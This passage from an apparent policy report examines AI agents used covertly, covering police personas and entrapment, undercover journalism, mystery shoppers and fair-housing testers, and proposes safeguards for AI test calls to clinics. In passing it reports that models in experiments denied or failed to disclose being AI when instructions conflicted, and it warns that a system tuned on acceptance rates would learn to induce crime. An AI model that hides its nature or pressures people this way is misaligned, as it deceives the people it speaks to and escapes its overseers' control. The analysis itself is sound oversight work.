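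The complaint about protesters is stronger. Someone who learns that fellow activists may be police software has a reason to stay out of political groups, even if nobody charges him. FBI headquarters would have to approve such an operation, but a county sheriff acting alone does not have to follow the FBI's guidelines. Criminal Legal News also warns that a persona might reach a trafficking victim instead of a trafficker, or encourage a vulnerable person to harm himself, and that detectives might leave awkward messages out of the record.

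Pinal County could have answered several of these objections without revealing any personas by publishing the categories of people the software may approach, the number it had approached and the rules for stopping. The supervisors who controlled the county's money knew too little to judge whether the program was worth keeping, which is hard to justify for a product with no known arrests.

### What a filter can enforce

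Some limits on an undercover agent depend on facts that a computer can check. Others require it to understand what a person means.

| Limit | What software outside the model can enforce | What still needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Approach only approved people | A list of permitted accounts | Whether a new contact is a suspect, a victim or a child |
| Do not press a reluctant person | A cap on approaches and on total time | Whether "not really my thing" is a refusal or haggling |
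| Commit only authorized crimes | A block on payments and files | Whether a vaguely worded deal falls within the authorization |
| Do not build a romantic attachment | A flag on declarations of love | Whether friendliness has become dependence |
| Discourage planned violence | An alert to a human officer | Whether a threat is serious, and what would calm the person |

*Jacobson* shows how little a filter on single messages can do. Most of the government's letters were surveys and appeals to free speech, which a filter for criminal proposals would not have caught. The problem was how many letters the government sent over two years and what they steered him toward. The letters also appeared to come from six separate senders, so a limit on each persona would have missed the pattern. Police would have to count approaches to a person across every persona they run and, if the person refuses, stop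 all approaches until an officer has read the exchange.

Written instructions are even weaker. Models in the disclosure experiments often did not follow a plain order to admit being AI when another instruction conflicted with it, and an instruction not to press a suspect would conflict with the agent's assignment to get evidence. The instruction is still worth giving, but police should assume that, like an officer's training, it will sometimes fail.

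The FBI requires its undercover employees to try to discourage violence when they learn that suspects are planning a violent crime. This may be the hardest duty to automate, because the AI agent has to recognize the plan, judge whether it is a boast, and calm the suspect without exposing the operation. An officer should take over when such a plan comes up, so one must be available whenever the software is running.

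### When a machine can ask everyone

An AI agent that talks to thousands of people can also approach the same person many more times than a human officer would have the patience to, which raises the risk of entrapment. If each approach had a 1 percent chance of catching an ordinary person in a weak moment, when he is broke, drunk or angry, and the attempts were independent, 100 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of catching him at least once.

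The software could instead make one polite offer to each of 10,000 people and pass the few who accept to detectives. Under *Jacobson*, a prompt acceptance is good evidence of predisposition, so most of these defendants would probably lose an entrapment defense in federal court. An English court would ask why the police had approached them at all. If officers had evidence that members of a forum were selling guns, the court might treat the forum like the pub in Guildford. A sweep through a city's social media accounts would be random virtue testing, even if every offer was polite.

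Under the FBI's rules, agents may use a setup that attracts people already inclined to commit the crime, which offers some of the benefit without the sweep. The Livonia profile worked roughly this way, since the officer waited for someone to write and then stated an age that should have ended the conversation. According to Criminal Legal News, Overwatch instead scans the internet for possible suspects and then adopts a persona. Police who let software choose suspects should have to show what evidence it used, and a person should check that evidence before the first message goes out.

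Making the same offer to many people can also help a defendant. Courts in California and Michigan ask whether police conduct would have induced a normally law-abiding person to commit the crime, a question judges have had to answer largely by intuition. A log of 10,000 identical offers would give them something closer to a measurement. The offer was probably not very tempting if three people accepted it, but if 3,000 did, the police would struggle to argue that all of them were already inclined to commit the crime. The defense can make that argument only if prosecutors hand over the conversations that failed as well as the one that led to the charge.

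A vendor might also be tempted to tune its system based on how many targets agree to commit a crime. That would train the system to induce crime, even if every written instruction forbade entrapment. A police contract should prohibit such tuning and should not pay the vendor per arrest.

### Who answers for what the software says

Under American entrapment law, the government can't escape responsibility for an informant's conduct by saying it didn't know about it. In *Sherman v. United States* (1958), an informant met Joseph Sherman at a doctor's office where both were being treated for addiction. The informant repeatedly pleaded with him for drugs, claiming to be suffering, until Sherman relapsed and supplied them. Government agents had not supervised those conversations, but the Supreme Court refused to let the government use an informer and then "claim disassociation through ignorance."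 The same rule should apply when a police force deploys a vendor's software and the software pleads with a suspect without being told to.

Personal responsibility is harder to assign. Most serious crimes require intent, and an officer who never expected the program to offer a suspect explosives probably did not intend the offer. In Britain, an authorization would protect only the conduct it described, and software probably can't hold one. It may therefore be impossible to convict anyone for a harmful act by the program, even though the act was unauthorized.

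The force can narrow this gap by making the officer who monitors the program's conversations responsible for them and giving that officer the power to stop any of them. The vendor should be responsible for changes it makes without telling the force, and for a product that exceeds the limits it was sold with. Neither arrangement will work unless an inspector can see the messages. IPCO now has a framework for identifying AI cases within its oversight, and in 2024 it visited every undercover unit in the UK. It reported good compliance and made 17 recommendations.

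### What carries over to AI agents

The law of entrapment applies unchanged to AI personas, because it concerns what the state did and how the defendant responded, and neither depends on whether an officer or an AI typed the messages. The British requirement that a criminal conduct authorization set clear parameters also applies, and those parameters matter even more for an AI agent that improvises than for an officer.

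The FBI must review an undercover employee's conduct "from time to time," but an AI agent would need more frequent review. An officer might meet a suspect twice between reviews, while an AI agent could make the same improper offer to hundreds of people overnight. Supervisors should sample the agent's conversations daily and suspend every copy when they find a serious breach. Testing should also replace the FBI's instruction in entrapment law, because explaining the law to a model doesn't ensure that the model will apply it. Tests with simulated suspects who refuse, hesitate or joke would give better evidence of whether it will.

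Police should not apply the emergency exceptions to AI agents. Officers may sometimes commit a crime without approval because someone, often the officer, could be killed in the time it takes to reach a supervisor. An AI agent is in no physical danger. If a suspect demands that it prove itself by committing a crime outside its authorization, it can refuse or stop replying, and the police lose only the persona.

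## Editors' approval and the public interest test in undercover journalism

In Britain and the United States, a newspaper editor can send a reporter undercover without advance approval from a court, minister or regulator, because a government that could veto an investigation could use the veto to protect itself. Editors instead apply the public interest test, which allows a journalist to deceive people only for a story of public importance that open methods cannot get. Readers, regulators and judges can object afterwards.

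### From a tip to a broadcast

The BBC's editorial guidelines contain one of the more demanding versions of this test. Suppose a former employee tells a BBC producer that staff at a care home sedate residents to keep them quiet, and the producer wants a reporter to get a job there and wear a hidden camera. The producer first needs prima facie evidence, meaning evidence that suggests wrongdoing unless it is rebutted, against the people the reporter will film. The former employee's account might be enough if messages or staff records support it, but a general belief that care homes mistreat people would not be. The guidelines normally forbid secret filming in the hope that something turns up, which journalists call a "fishing expedition."

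The producer must also explain why asking openly would probably fail and why the program needs the footage as evidence. Inspection reports and interviews with families might be enough to tell the story without a hidden camera. If they aren't, the reporter may use only as much deception as the job requires.

The proposal goes to the BBC's Editorial Policy advisers, and then a senior editor in the producer's division decides whether to approve it. If an independent company is making the program, the BBC's commissioning editor decides. The advisers have less reason than the producer to want the footage, but they work for the same broadcaster.

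Editors approve secret filming and its broadcast separately. After filming, they review the footage and decide again whether the public interest outweighs the intrusion. The BBC keeps a record of the approval process even if it refuses the request or never airs the material. Its guidelines allow some secret filming without a suspect, for consumer or social research that could not be done any other way.

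The Times took similar steps before it secretly filmed Scott Benton, a Conservative member of Parliament, in March 2023. Benton complained to the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), the regulator that most British newspapers have joined, so IPSO's *21062-23 Benton v The Times* (2024) describes those steps in unusual detail. In the summer of 2022, reporters studied politicians' declarations of gifts, filed freedom of information requests and spoke to a dozen people in and around Parliament. Some sources suspected Benton and other MPs of doing favors for gambling companies, but they had no proof.

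The reporters wrote a nine-page proposal and discussed it with the paper's lawyers. They then invented an investment company with a website, and office addresses and answering services in London and India. Final approval came in early December, after the head of the legal department had discussed the plan with the editor. In January, lawyers and editors reviewed the questions for Benton to make sure they would not lead him toward an answer.

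At the meeting, Benton guaranteed he could leak a government paper on gambling at least 48 hours before its release. He also offered to submit parliamentary questions and seemed happy with £2,000 to £4,000 a month. The editors met again to decide whether to publish and cut passages that made him look bad but did not serve the public interest.

### What the codes require

The Times had to follow Clause 10 of the Editors' Code, which IPSO enforces. According to the Editors' Code of Practice Committee's *The Code in full*, the clause covers misrepresentation and subterfuge, "including by agents or intermediaries." It generally allows them only when they are in the public interest and the press cannot get the material another way.

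An editor who buys a story from a freelancer is responsible for how the freelancer got it, according to the Editors' Code of Practice Committee's *The Editors' Codebook* (2026). In one case, a freelancer supplied the Sunday Mirror with a story about Brooks Newmark, a minister who had sent an explicit picture to a reporter posing as a female party activist. IPSO accepted the deception but held that the editor had to ensure the deception complied with the code. The words "agents or intermediaries" in Clause 10 of the code were presumably meant for people, but AI agents fit the clause more easily than they fit the British law on police sources, because the clause restricts what the newspaper does, whether a person or a machine acts for it.

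The Codebook tells editors to have evidence against every person and institution they investigate, and to record how they reached each decision. They cannot justify an investigation by what it later uncovered, and they need stronger reasons for more elaborate deception. In a case about a shop that sold cannabis flowers, IPSO asked for little justification because the reporter had acted as a customer, without inventing an identity or denying that she was a journalist.

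Broadcasters answer to Ofcom, a statutory regulator. Under Ofcom's *Section eight* (2021), they should normally record secretly only if they have prima facie evidence of a story in the public interest, have reason to expect more evidence, and need the recording to make the program credible. They must separately justify broadcasting the recording. A broadcaster that records a phone call should normally identify itself and explain the purpose at the start. An AI agent that phoned under a false name for a documentary would therefore need a public interest defense even if it admitted being an AI.

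The American code is much shorter. In its 2014 version, the Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ), a voluntary association, tells reporters to avoid undercover methods unless open ones will not produce information vital to the public. In the 1996 version, the society also told them to explain such methods in the story, but it later dropped that sentence.

| Rules | Who must follow them | Evidence needed first | Enforcement |
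|---|---|---|---|
| BBC guidelines | BBC staff and companies that make its programs | Prima facie evidence against the people filmed, except in some research | Internal discipline and complaints |
| Editors' Code | Publishers that have signed a contract with IPSO | Credible evidence against each person investigated | Published rulings and, in extreme cases, fines |
| Ofcom's code | British broadcasters | Prima facie evidence of a story in the public interest | Published rulings and fines |
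| SPJ code | Nobody is legally bound | Not specified | None |

### Judging the editor afterward

An undercover story usually reveals how it was obtained. The Times could hardly report what Benton had offered without explaining that the company was fake, so readers could judge the newspaper's deception as well as the MP's conduct. Benton also learned who had deceived him and where to complain.

Before publishing, journalists normally put their allegations to the target. The Times printed Benton's explanation that he had worried the job would break parliamentary rules and had not contacted the company again. Ofcom expects broadcasters to give people they accuse a fair chance to respond, whether or not the reporting was undercover. In May 2026 it partly upheld a police watchdog's complaint about a BBC documentary on a fatal police shooting (Jacques, 2026, *Ofcom partially upholds IOPC's complaint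 over 'unfair' treatment in Chris Kaba documentary*). When the supermarket chain Iceland complained about a BBC investigation that had put an undercover reporter in one of its stores, Ofcom found that the company had had enough time to respond (iMediaEthics, *BBC's Iceland investigation not unfair, regulator says*). Because the target replies after the undercover work is done, the reply can correct the story but cannot prevent the deception.

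Regulators sometimes rule against an editor even when the story is in the public interest. In 2013 the Press Complaints Commission, IPSO's predecessor, upheld a complaint from Nicki McLellan, a doctor's receptionist. The Kent and Sussex Courier had used subterfuge and hidden devices to report that she targeted patients as a saleswoman. *Local newspaper's undercover probe was in the public interest but still wrong* (Turvill, 2013) reports that the newspaper had no evidence of wrongdoing when it began. In a statement quoted by InPublishing, the commission praised the newspaper's motives but was not persuaded that it had properly considered its methods in advance. The newspaper published the ruling on page six.

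IPSO rejected Benton's complaint. He had argued that the reporters created wrongdoing instead of exposing it, and that he had signed no contract and taken no money. IPSO concluded from the paper's memos that it had reasonably believed beforehand that deceiving him would serve the public interest. IPSO did not decide whether he had broken parliamentary rules.

Parliament's inquiry partly supported Benton. The standards commissioner found no evidence that he had broken the rules outside the meeting, and accepted that some of the questions had encouraged him in a certain direction. But the Standards Committee called his breach "extremely serious". It also considered whether the reporters had drawn him into something he was reluctant to do, much as an English judge would in a case of police entrapment, and found nothing to suggest that they had.

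IPSO's reasoning on proportionality was thin. It accepted that the subterfuge had been "extensive" but called it proportionate because Benton was an MP and the paper could not have got the information otherwise. The second reason shows that the deception was necessary, but not that the story was important enough to justify it. Press Gazette quotes IPSO using almost the same sentence to approve the Daily Mail's undercover work on an immigration lawyer. Ofcom at least considers the competing interests separately. In a case about secret filming for ITV Wales, Ofcom (2024) accepted that the woman filmed had a legitimate expectation of privacy before finding that the broadcaster's rights outweighed it.

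A newspaper can also avoid outside regulation. IPSO's authority comes from contracts that publishers choose to sign, and the Guardian and the Financial Times have not joined. Anyone deceived by one of them has to use that paper's own complaints process or go to court.

### Food Lion v. Capital Cities/ABC

The best-known American court case about undercover reporting began in early 1992, when producers at ABC's *PrimeTime Live* heard that Food Lion supermarkets were selling spoiled meat, and that employees bleached it to remove the smell and ground expired beef in with fresh. With their superiors' approval, reporters Lynne Dale and Susan Barnett applied for jobs under false identities, with invented references and work histories. Barnett worked at a deli counter in South Carolina for two weeks, and Dale wrapped meat in North Carolina for one. They recorded about 45 hours of video with cameras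 hidden on their bodies, and ABC broadcast some of it that November.

Food Lion sued over the reporters' methods rather than for libel, because a libel claim would have required proof that ABC had knowingly or recklessly broadcast something false. A jury found ABC liable in December 1996 and set the damages the next month, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. It awarded $1,400 for fraud and $1 each for disloyalty and trespass. It also awarded $1,500 under a state law on unfair trade practices, but Food Lion had to choose between that and the fraud damages, and chose the fraud damages. The jury added $5,545,750 in punitive damages against ABC and two producers, but none against the reporters. The trial judge cut these to $315,000.

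The Fourth Circuit left Food Lion with $2 in damages on appeal. In *Food Lion, Inc. v. Capital Cities/ABC, Inc.* (1999), the court held by two votes to one that lying to get the jobs was not fraud, because the lies had not caused the losses the company claimed. Food Lion wanted $1,944.62 for hiring and training costs and $487.73 for wages. But either side could end the employment at any time, so the company could not reasonably count on the reporters staying. The reporters had also earned their wages by doing the work, and Dale's supervisor had said she would "make a good meat wrapper."

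The false applications did not make the reporters trespassers either. They were liable because they filmed in areas of the stores closed to the public, for ABC's benefit, while Food Lion was paying them. This broke an employee's duty of loyalty. It also went beyond what Food Lion had let them in to do, which made it trespass. Judge Paul Niemeyer dissented on fraud, because the reporters had never intended to become real employees and Food Lion had paid to train people who were certain to leave.

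Food Lion also wanted compensation for the sales and goodwill it lost after the broadcast. The court refused, because under the First Amendment a company must meet the strict standard for libel to collect damages for harm to its reputation. The court therefore protected the publication and penalized the deception with only two dollars in damages. American newsrooms still seem to have become more wary of undercover work, probably because even this small loss had required years of litigation.

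Food Lion would have had a harder case to win if an AI agent had taken a remote job answering its customers' emails. The only claims that survived the appeal were for breach of loyalty and trespass, and both were against the reporters, Dale and Barnett, personally. Software has no legal duty of loyalty, and an agent working remotely would not have physically entered Food Lion's premises. Food Lion would have had to show that ABC itself had broken a duty to it, or rely on laws against unauthorized access to computers.

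### AI agents in the newsroom

There is little sign that newsrooms used AI agents or AI personas for undercover investigations in 2025 or 2026. The closest precedent is a 2024 podcast, *Shell Game*, in which the journalist Evan Ratliff connected a chatbot to a clone of his voice and had it phone customer service lines, scammers and people he knew. Ratliff wanted to explore the technology rather than expose wrongdoing, and he told listeners what he had done.

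Newsroom AI policies deal mainly with what the audience reads or hears. The Associated Press tells its journalists to treat generative AI output as unvetted source material. The BBC requires human editors to oversee its use of AI and to be open with audiences about it. Neither rule settles whether an AI agent may deceive a source. The EU's duty to disclose AI has no exemption for journalism, so a newsroom using AI undercover there would need a human to review and send each message.

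Editors would also have to know that the agent's transcripts were genuine. *Panorama documentary found in 'serious' breach of accuracy and fairness rules* describes a ruling against the BBC over a program containing a 45-second sequence that the broadcaster could not authenticate. The ruling required the BBC to be able to stand by the work of outside journalists as well as its own. A newsroom that runs the agent itself can keep the original logs, but one that buys a text file from a freelancer may be unable to tell whether the freelancer deleted a refusal or invented a confession.

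### When anyone can claim to be a journalist

How well the public interest test works depends on what the person applying it has to lose. The editor of The Times could lose his job and his reputation, and his paper must print any ruling against it. A man with a grudge can have an AI agent befriend his former colleagues under a false name and call this journalism, but he has no readers or reputation to protect.

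If only recognized journalists could use undisclosed agents, someone would have to decide who counts, and a government that kept the list of journalists could remove its critics from it. In 1985 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that Costa Rica's compulsory licensing of journalists violated freedom of expression. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the US Supreme Court described press freedom as belonging to the lonely pamphleteer as much as to a large publisher.

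This is a good reason not to license people, but it does not rule out conditions on what they do. British data protection law has an exemption for journalism that anyone can use, provided they intend to publish and reasonably believe that publication would be in the public interest. A law that allowed undisclosed AI agents for reporting could likewise require a written justification before the agent sends its first message, which the man with a grudge would struggle to write. It could also require a named person who answers for the agent, complete logs and publication of the method.

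Requiring a written public interest justification would not stop a determined propagandist. In 2017 a woman working with Project Veritas, an activist group known for secret recordings, falsely told the Washington Post that the Senate candidate Roy Moore had made her pregnant when she was a teenager. The Post checked her story, discovered the deception and reported it. The group could easily have written a memo beforehand justifying the deception as a way to expose media bias. With AI agents, it could send different false witnesses to hundreds of newsrooms, many of which have too few reporters to investigate them.

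### What carries over to AI agents

The questions in the public interest test stay the same when an editor wants to use an AI agent. The editor still needs evidence beforehand and a reason why open methods will not work. The editor must still decide separately whether to deceive and whether to publish, and record the reasons at the time. The rule that editors answer for agents and intermediaries also applies, so a newspaper cannot blame the company that supplied the model.

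The ban on fishing expeditions needs a numerical limit. The Times took about nine months from its first research to the Benton story, but an AI agent could offer the same job to all 650 members of the House of Commons in an afternoon. Like a police authorizing officer, an editor should therefore approve a list of named people, with the evidence against each. Before publication, someone should read the whole exchange with every person the story accuses, because excerpts may not show how hard the agent pressed.

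Publishing a story does not ensure that everyone who was approached learns of the deception. If three of the 650 MPs took the job, the paper would name them, and the other 647 might never learn that the offer was fake. The Editors' Code covers newsgathering even if nothing is published, but people do not complain about an approach they still believe was genuine. Reputation can restrain an editor but not an anonymous principal, so a rule for AI agents has to require a named person whom the target can find and sue.

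## Standing permission for routine tests: mystery shoppers and discrimination testers

A supermarket chain can decide once to use mystery shoppers and then send them into its stores every week, whereas an editor has to justify each undercover story. No one weighs the evidence against a particular clerk before a visit. Organizations permit these deceptions as a class because each one imposes little on the person deceived. The shopper asks for something the business offers to anyone and leaves after a few minutes. The company can also warn its staff that tests occur without spoiling the tests, which the police can't do with a suspect.

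Regulators and trade bodies use the method too. Each year, shoppers test one in ten members of a British consumer code for companies that install renewable energy systems, according to RECC's *Mystery shopping*. CGAP, which works on financial services for poor people, describes a test of money transfer agents in which most of those who quoted a fee to shoppers quoted the wrong one. An inspector who questioned the agents openly would probably have missed this, because agents who don't know the right fee can't report the problem.

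### What the industry codes require

Professional associations wrote most of the rules for commercial mystery shopping. *Mystery Shopping Studies* (2005), from ESOMAR, the worldwide association of market researchers, requires a company to tell its staff and any works council beforehand that tests will take place within some future period. The company must also tell them what the tests are for, whether the reports will identify individuals and whether anyone will make recordings. Staff who earn commission must also be told whether the company will consider compensating them for commission lost while serving a fake customer.

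Britain's Market Research Society lets employers give this notice in a contract, a staff handbook or a newsletter, without saying when the tests will come or what kind of shopper to expect (MRS, 2011). ESOMAR/GRBN (2021), a guideline that ESOMAR issued with a network of research associations, goes further and requires researchers to confirm that the client has already obtained the staff's consent. That consent isn't very free if an employee can refuse only by leaving the job. But even notice without consent makes the test a shallow secret, in Pozen's sense, because staff know that any customer might be a mystery shopper.

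The associations differ on whether test results may be used against staff. ESOMAR's 2005 rules forbid clients from using the findings to discipline or otherwise disadvantage staff. Under the MRS guidelines, training and rewards are preferable, but results may affect employment terms if the employer has made this clear. MRS's binding regulations (2024) classify a test used for appraisals, pay or bonuses as a non-research project, which members must describe honestly. ESOMAR's ban is the safer rule for AI callers, since a clerk could otherwise lose a bonus because of a transcription error.

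The burden mystery shoppers place on people is mostly the time they take. Under ESOMAR's rules, a shopper who buys nothing should take no more time than an ordinary customer with the same question. A shopper who makes a booking that isn't part of the main test must cancel it as quickly as possible.

A company can't warn a rival's staff, so the rules for testing competitors limit what the shopper may collect. MRS's *Code of Conduct 2023* (2023) allows recording only when a company tests its own organization and has told the staff. Under the older MRS guidelines, shoppers should also avoid testing one outlet so often that they disrupt its business, and should ideally buy something typical of the shop, such as gasoline at a gas station.

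| | The client's own staff | A competitor's staff |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Required in advance, without dates | Not possible |
| Recording | Allowed if the employer has told them | Forbidden |
| Identifying individuals | Allowed if the employer has told them | Forbidden; results appear only in aggregate |
| Time | About what an ordinary customer would take | The same, and no test likely to cause substantial disadvantage |

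MRS lets a regulator follow the rules for testing a company's own staff if the regulator has made sure that the people it tests know about the method. Otherwise, the regulator must treat them like a competitor's staff and collect nothing about identifiable individuals.

These codes bind only those who have agreed to them. MRS can expel a member for breaking its rules. The Mystery Shopping Professionals Association also binds its members to a code of conduct, but its American branch does not arbitrate or mediate disputes between members, according to MSPA Americas' *Code of Ethics*. A clerk with a complaint about a company outside both associations would have to rely on his employer or the law.

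### Whether an AI shopper may stay silent

The newest code makes it difficult for AI shoppers to avoid disclosing themselves. The International Chamber of Commerce and ESOMAR's code (ICC/ESOMAR, 2025) requires researchers who collect data with a synthetic persona to notify people clearly at the beginning. A synthetic persona is a digital representation of a person, generated to mimic how real people behave, which fairly describes an AI caller posing as a patient. The code is mandatory for ESOMAR's members, and more than 60 associations have endorsed it, according to ICC (2025).

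Because the code doesn't mention mystery shopping, there is some room for argument. The code requires researchers to identify themselves promptly, but a human mystery shopper who did so would ruin the test. ESOMAR's own guideline accepts human mystery shopping, so this duty can't apply literally in every case, and a vendor could argue that the duty to announce a synthetic persona is equally flexible.

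That argument is weak. The code lets researchers explain the research later if the method makes it impossible to do so at the start, but it makes no such allowance for synthetic personas. An AI shopper can say that it is an AI without revealing the test, so it has less excuse for hiding that fact than a human shopper has for hiding his job.

Both duties apply only when researchers collect personal data. An AI caller that kept neither the receptionist's name nor her voice might avoid them, although it would have to process her voice to answer her. The researchers would still have to tell the client that they used AI to compile the data and how closely people supervised it. If the AI played a significant role in published findings, they would have to tell the public as well.

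### Fair housing testers

Discrimination testers usually work in pairs. A Black tester and a white tester with similar incomes and families ask the same landlord about apartments, and each writes down the answer. In a 2012 study for the US housing department, researchers ran more than 8,000 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas. Agents mentioned roughly 11 percent fewer homes to Black testers than to equally qualified white testers. Few renters could discover this themselves, because each hears only one answer.

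Testers can also sue, under *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982). According to the complaint, a fair housing group in Richmond, Virginia, sent Sylvia Coleman, who was Black, and Kent Willis, who was white, to ask about apartments in 1978. Havens told Willis that it had vacancies and repeatedly told Coleman that it had none. Coleman had never meant to rent, so Havens argued that the lie hadn't harmed her. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the false answer was itself the injury, because the Fair Housing Act forbids telling "any person" that a home is unavailable because of race when it is available. Willis had no claim as a tester because Havens had told him the truth.

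Private groups that test for housing discrimination don't need an official's approval for each test. Where the housing department pays for the testing, its rules have barred testers and organizations that have an economic interest in the outcome or compete with the business being tested. Mystery shopping codes have no such rule, and a company that sells AI test calls by the thousand has a financial interest in finding problems that call for more tests.

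Software could match test pairs more closely than human testers can. Two people differ in charm, patience and tone of voice, but an AI caller can keep its script and pace constant and change only the name or accent. Such pairs could also supply evidence that may become scarce. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Private Again*, argue that shopping agents that hide the buyer's identity will prevent sellers from discriminating, but will also make any remaining discrimination very hard to prove. A victim often needs a comparator, a similar customer whom the seller treated better, and anonymous agents all look alike. Test callers can create comparators because the tester decides what each one reveals. These tests would cover only the treatment of customers who still reveal who they are, but those are the customers whom sellers can discriminate against.

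An AI tester would be less useful in court than a human one. Software probably isn't "any person", so a landlord who lies to it may not injure anyone under *Havens*. The group running it could sue for the harm to its own work, as the Richmond group did. But in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court called *Havens* "an unusual case" and held that an organization can't gain a right to sue just by spending money. A fair housing group would do better to use software to find landlords who may be discriminating, then send human testers.

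Testers who file many lawsuits were controversial before AI. Deborah Laufer, who has a disability, searched hotel websites for missing accessibility information and sued more than 600 hotels, many of which she had no plans to visit. The Supreme Court took up one of her cases but dismissed it as moot in 2023, without deciding whether she could sue. Software could check many more websites than Laufer did, which would make violations easier to find but may also make courts less willing to hear such cases.

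### Covert tests by the US government

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, doesn't warn its targets before a covert test. It has repeatedly used fictitious applicants to apply for subsidized insurance on the federal health marketplace. In December 2025 it reported that the marketplace had approved all four of its applicants for 2024, and that 18 of its 20 applicants for 2025 still had coverage in September 2025. These results show that the marketplace's checks can fail, but the sample is too small to measure how common fraud is.

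Government testers make mistakes too. In August 2010 the GAO told the Senate that staff at all 15 for-profit colleges it had tested had made deceptive or otherwise questionable statements to undercover applicants. That November it issued a corrected report that softened several examples. The investigators had used hidden cameras, so the report could be checked against the footage.

Testing doctors by phone proved harder politically. In 2011 the US health department planned to have callers pose as new patients at 4,185 primary care practices in nine states. Each practice would get one call from someone claiming private insurance and one from someone claiming public insurance, to show whether it turned away publicly insured patients. About a tenth would also get a third call, from someone who said they were calling for the department. Comparing the answers from the disclosed and undercover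 calls would have shown how much the deception added.

The department dropped the plan that June, within days of a New York Times report on it. Doctors called it spying and complained that the government would waste the time of offices that were already too busy. Republicans in Congress took up the complaint. The department said it had reviewed public comments and that "now is not the time" for the project.

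A study published the same month showed that the method itself worked. Joanna Bisgaier and Karin Rhodes had callers pose as mothers seeking appointments for their children at 273 specialty clinics in the Chicago area. The clinics refused 66 percent of the children with public insurance and 11 percent of those with private insurance. The health department had invited public comment on its plan, but many doctors apparently first learned of it from the news. If a notice is meant to make secret calls acceptable, it has to reach the offices that will be called.

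In 2024 the federal agency CMS issued a rule making such surveys compulsory in states that pay private insurers to run Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. These states must commission yearly secret shopper surveys to check the insurers' directories and how soon patients can see a doctor. The longest permitted wait for a routine appointment is 15 business days in primary care and 10 in outpatient mental health care, and an insurer must meet the standard at least 90 percent of the time. The surveyor must be independent of both the insurers and the state's Medicaid agency. As issued, the rule applies from the first contract year that begins on or after July 9, 2028, so no state was yet required to run a survey in 2026.

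### AI test callers

Companies sell AI mystery shoppers, but there is little public evidence of how accurate they are or that regulators used them in 2025 or 2026. Good evidence would report the number of calls, a comparison with human callers to the same businesses, and whether the AI identified itself. Vendors' claims seldom include all three.

The closest well-documented systems identify themselves, as the interviewer in *AI Telephone Surveying* did. In 2025 Google began offering an AI that phones local businesses to ask about prices and availability for a user. It tells the business that the call is automated and comes from Google, and businesses can opt out. Such a call can collect a price or a date without deception, but it can't show how a business treats an ordinary caller, because the staff know the call is automated.

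### Two thousand calls to clinics

Suppose the regulator in the clinic example works for an American state, since EU law would require its software to disclose that it is an AI. It plans 2,000 calls of four minutes each, which would take about 133 hours of receptionists' time. At $20 an hour, that would cost the clinics about $2,700. A regulator with human callers has to pay them for at least as many hours, so it has a reason not to call too often. With AI callers, the clinics bear most of the cost. If ten insurers each ran the same survey every month, clinics would lose 16,000 hours a year, the work of about eight full-time receptionists.

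The agency's head should approve the survey once, after a panel that includes clinic staff and patients has reviewed the script. The approval should name the software version, clinics and dates, and cap calls at 2,000 in total and two per clinic. As under the Medicaid rule, the contractor making the calls should be independent of the agency and the insurers. Lawyers must also check federal robocall law, which treats AI voices as artificial and generally requires calls that use them to begin by naming whoever is responsible. If an exemption for state agencies doesn't cover the contractor, the regulator will need human callers or open calls.

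The caller may give an invented name and date of birth, say it is looking for a new doctor, name an insurance plan and ask for the first routine appointment. It shouldn't mention symptoms, because they could get it an appointment ahead of a real patient. If the receptionist asks for an insurance number, the caller should say it can't provide one, since an invented number could belong to a real person. It should accept the first answer without pleading.

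If the receptionist asks whether the caller is an AI, it should say yes, give her a number at the agency where she can verify the call, and hang up. The regulator would lose one call in 2,000, whereas an undercover officer who admits his job may lose a year's work and perhaps his life. Even if one receptionist in 20 asked, the regulator would still have 1,900 calls. It should report the 100 interrupted calls separately, because clinics that question callers may also treat them differently. Models sometimes deny being AI even when instructed to admit it, so separate software should listen for the question and trigger a fixed answer.

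The caller must never hold a real appointment, even briefly. ESOMAR's rule about canceling quickly isn't strict enough here, because a patient who phones while the slot looks full may go without care. The caller should get the date and decline it before the receptionist enters anything. If 1 percent of calls accidentally ended in a booking, 20 patients could lose a place, so the contractor needs someone on duty who can phone the clinic and cancel at once. The caller must also stay off emergency lines and leave no messages that staff have to return.

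Keeping a record of the calls is harder. An auditor needs to know what both sides said, but some states forbid recording a call without everyone's consent, and MRS allows recording only if staff know in advance. Insurers could write notice of recorded tests into their contracts with clinics and require the clinics to tell their staff, though some states may require more. If staff have not been told, the contractor should keep only the software's own words and a coded result.

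The regulator should also check the software's accuracy. Human callers could repeat 200 of the calls, which would take another 13 hours of clinic time. If they got the same result as the software in 190 of them, the true rate of agreement would probably lie between 91 and 97 percent. Some disagreements would come from calendars that changed between the two calls, so the second call should follow soon after the first.

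The regulator could measure how disclosure changes clinics' responses by having the software announce itself in half the calls, 1,000 chosen at random. If clinics offered timely appointments to about 60 percent of callers, a gap of more than four or five percentage points between the two halves would be unlikely to arise by chance. If the gap were smaller, the next survey could disclose the AI with little effect on the results.

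Before the survey begins, the regulator should tell clinics that software may phone them posing as a patient, that it will admit to being an AI if asked, and the maximum number of calls to expect. This notice might lead many more receptionists to ask. If so many asked that the survey stopped working, the regulator would have to return to human callers, but it would have learned that clinics don't accept the method.

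After the survey, each clinic should get the date of its call, the answer its staff gave and a way to dispute the result. Insurers should get a list of directory errors to correct, and the public should get the totals and the method. The reports shouldn't name receptionists, and the regulator should forbid clinics and insurers from disciplining anyone over a call.

### What carries over to AI agents

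Organizations that use AI callers should still warn staff that tests occur, keep each test short, record only people who have been notified, and report on unwarned staff only in aggregate. These rules protect the person who answers the phone, who needs the same protection whether the caller is a human or a machine.

The notice to staff should mention software, because staff who know about human shoppers haven't been told to expect it. Besides limits on the length of each call, there should be a yearly cap on the total time all testers may take from one business. A regulator is better placed to track that total than competing vendors. Permission for a class of tests should cover only calls that follow the approved script. Human shoppers may vary their lines a little, but an AI that invents a sick child has carried out a deception nobody approved.

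Two safeguards fail when AI agents replace human testers. The cost of human callers no longer limits the number of tests, and a tester's own right to sue under *Havens* probably doesn't extend to software. Class-wide permission also loses its justification when the test can seriously harm the person deceived. A suspect may go to prison for giving a wrong answer to a police persona, while a receptionist should face no penalty for telling an AI caller the wrong date.

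## Ethics review and debriefing in research that deceives

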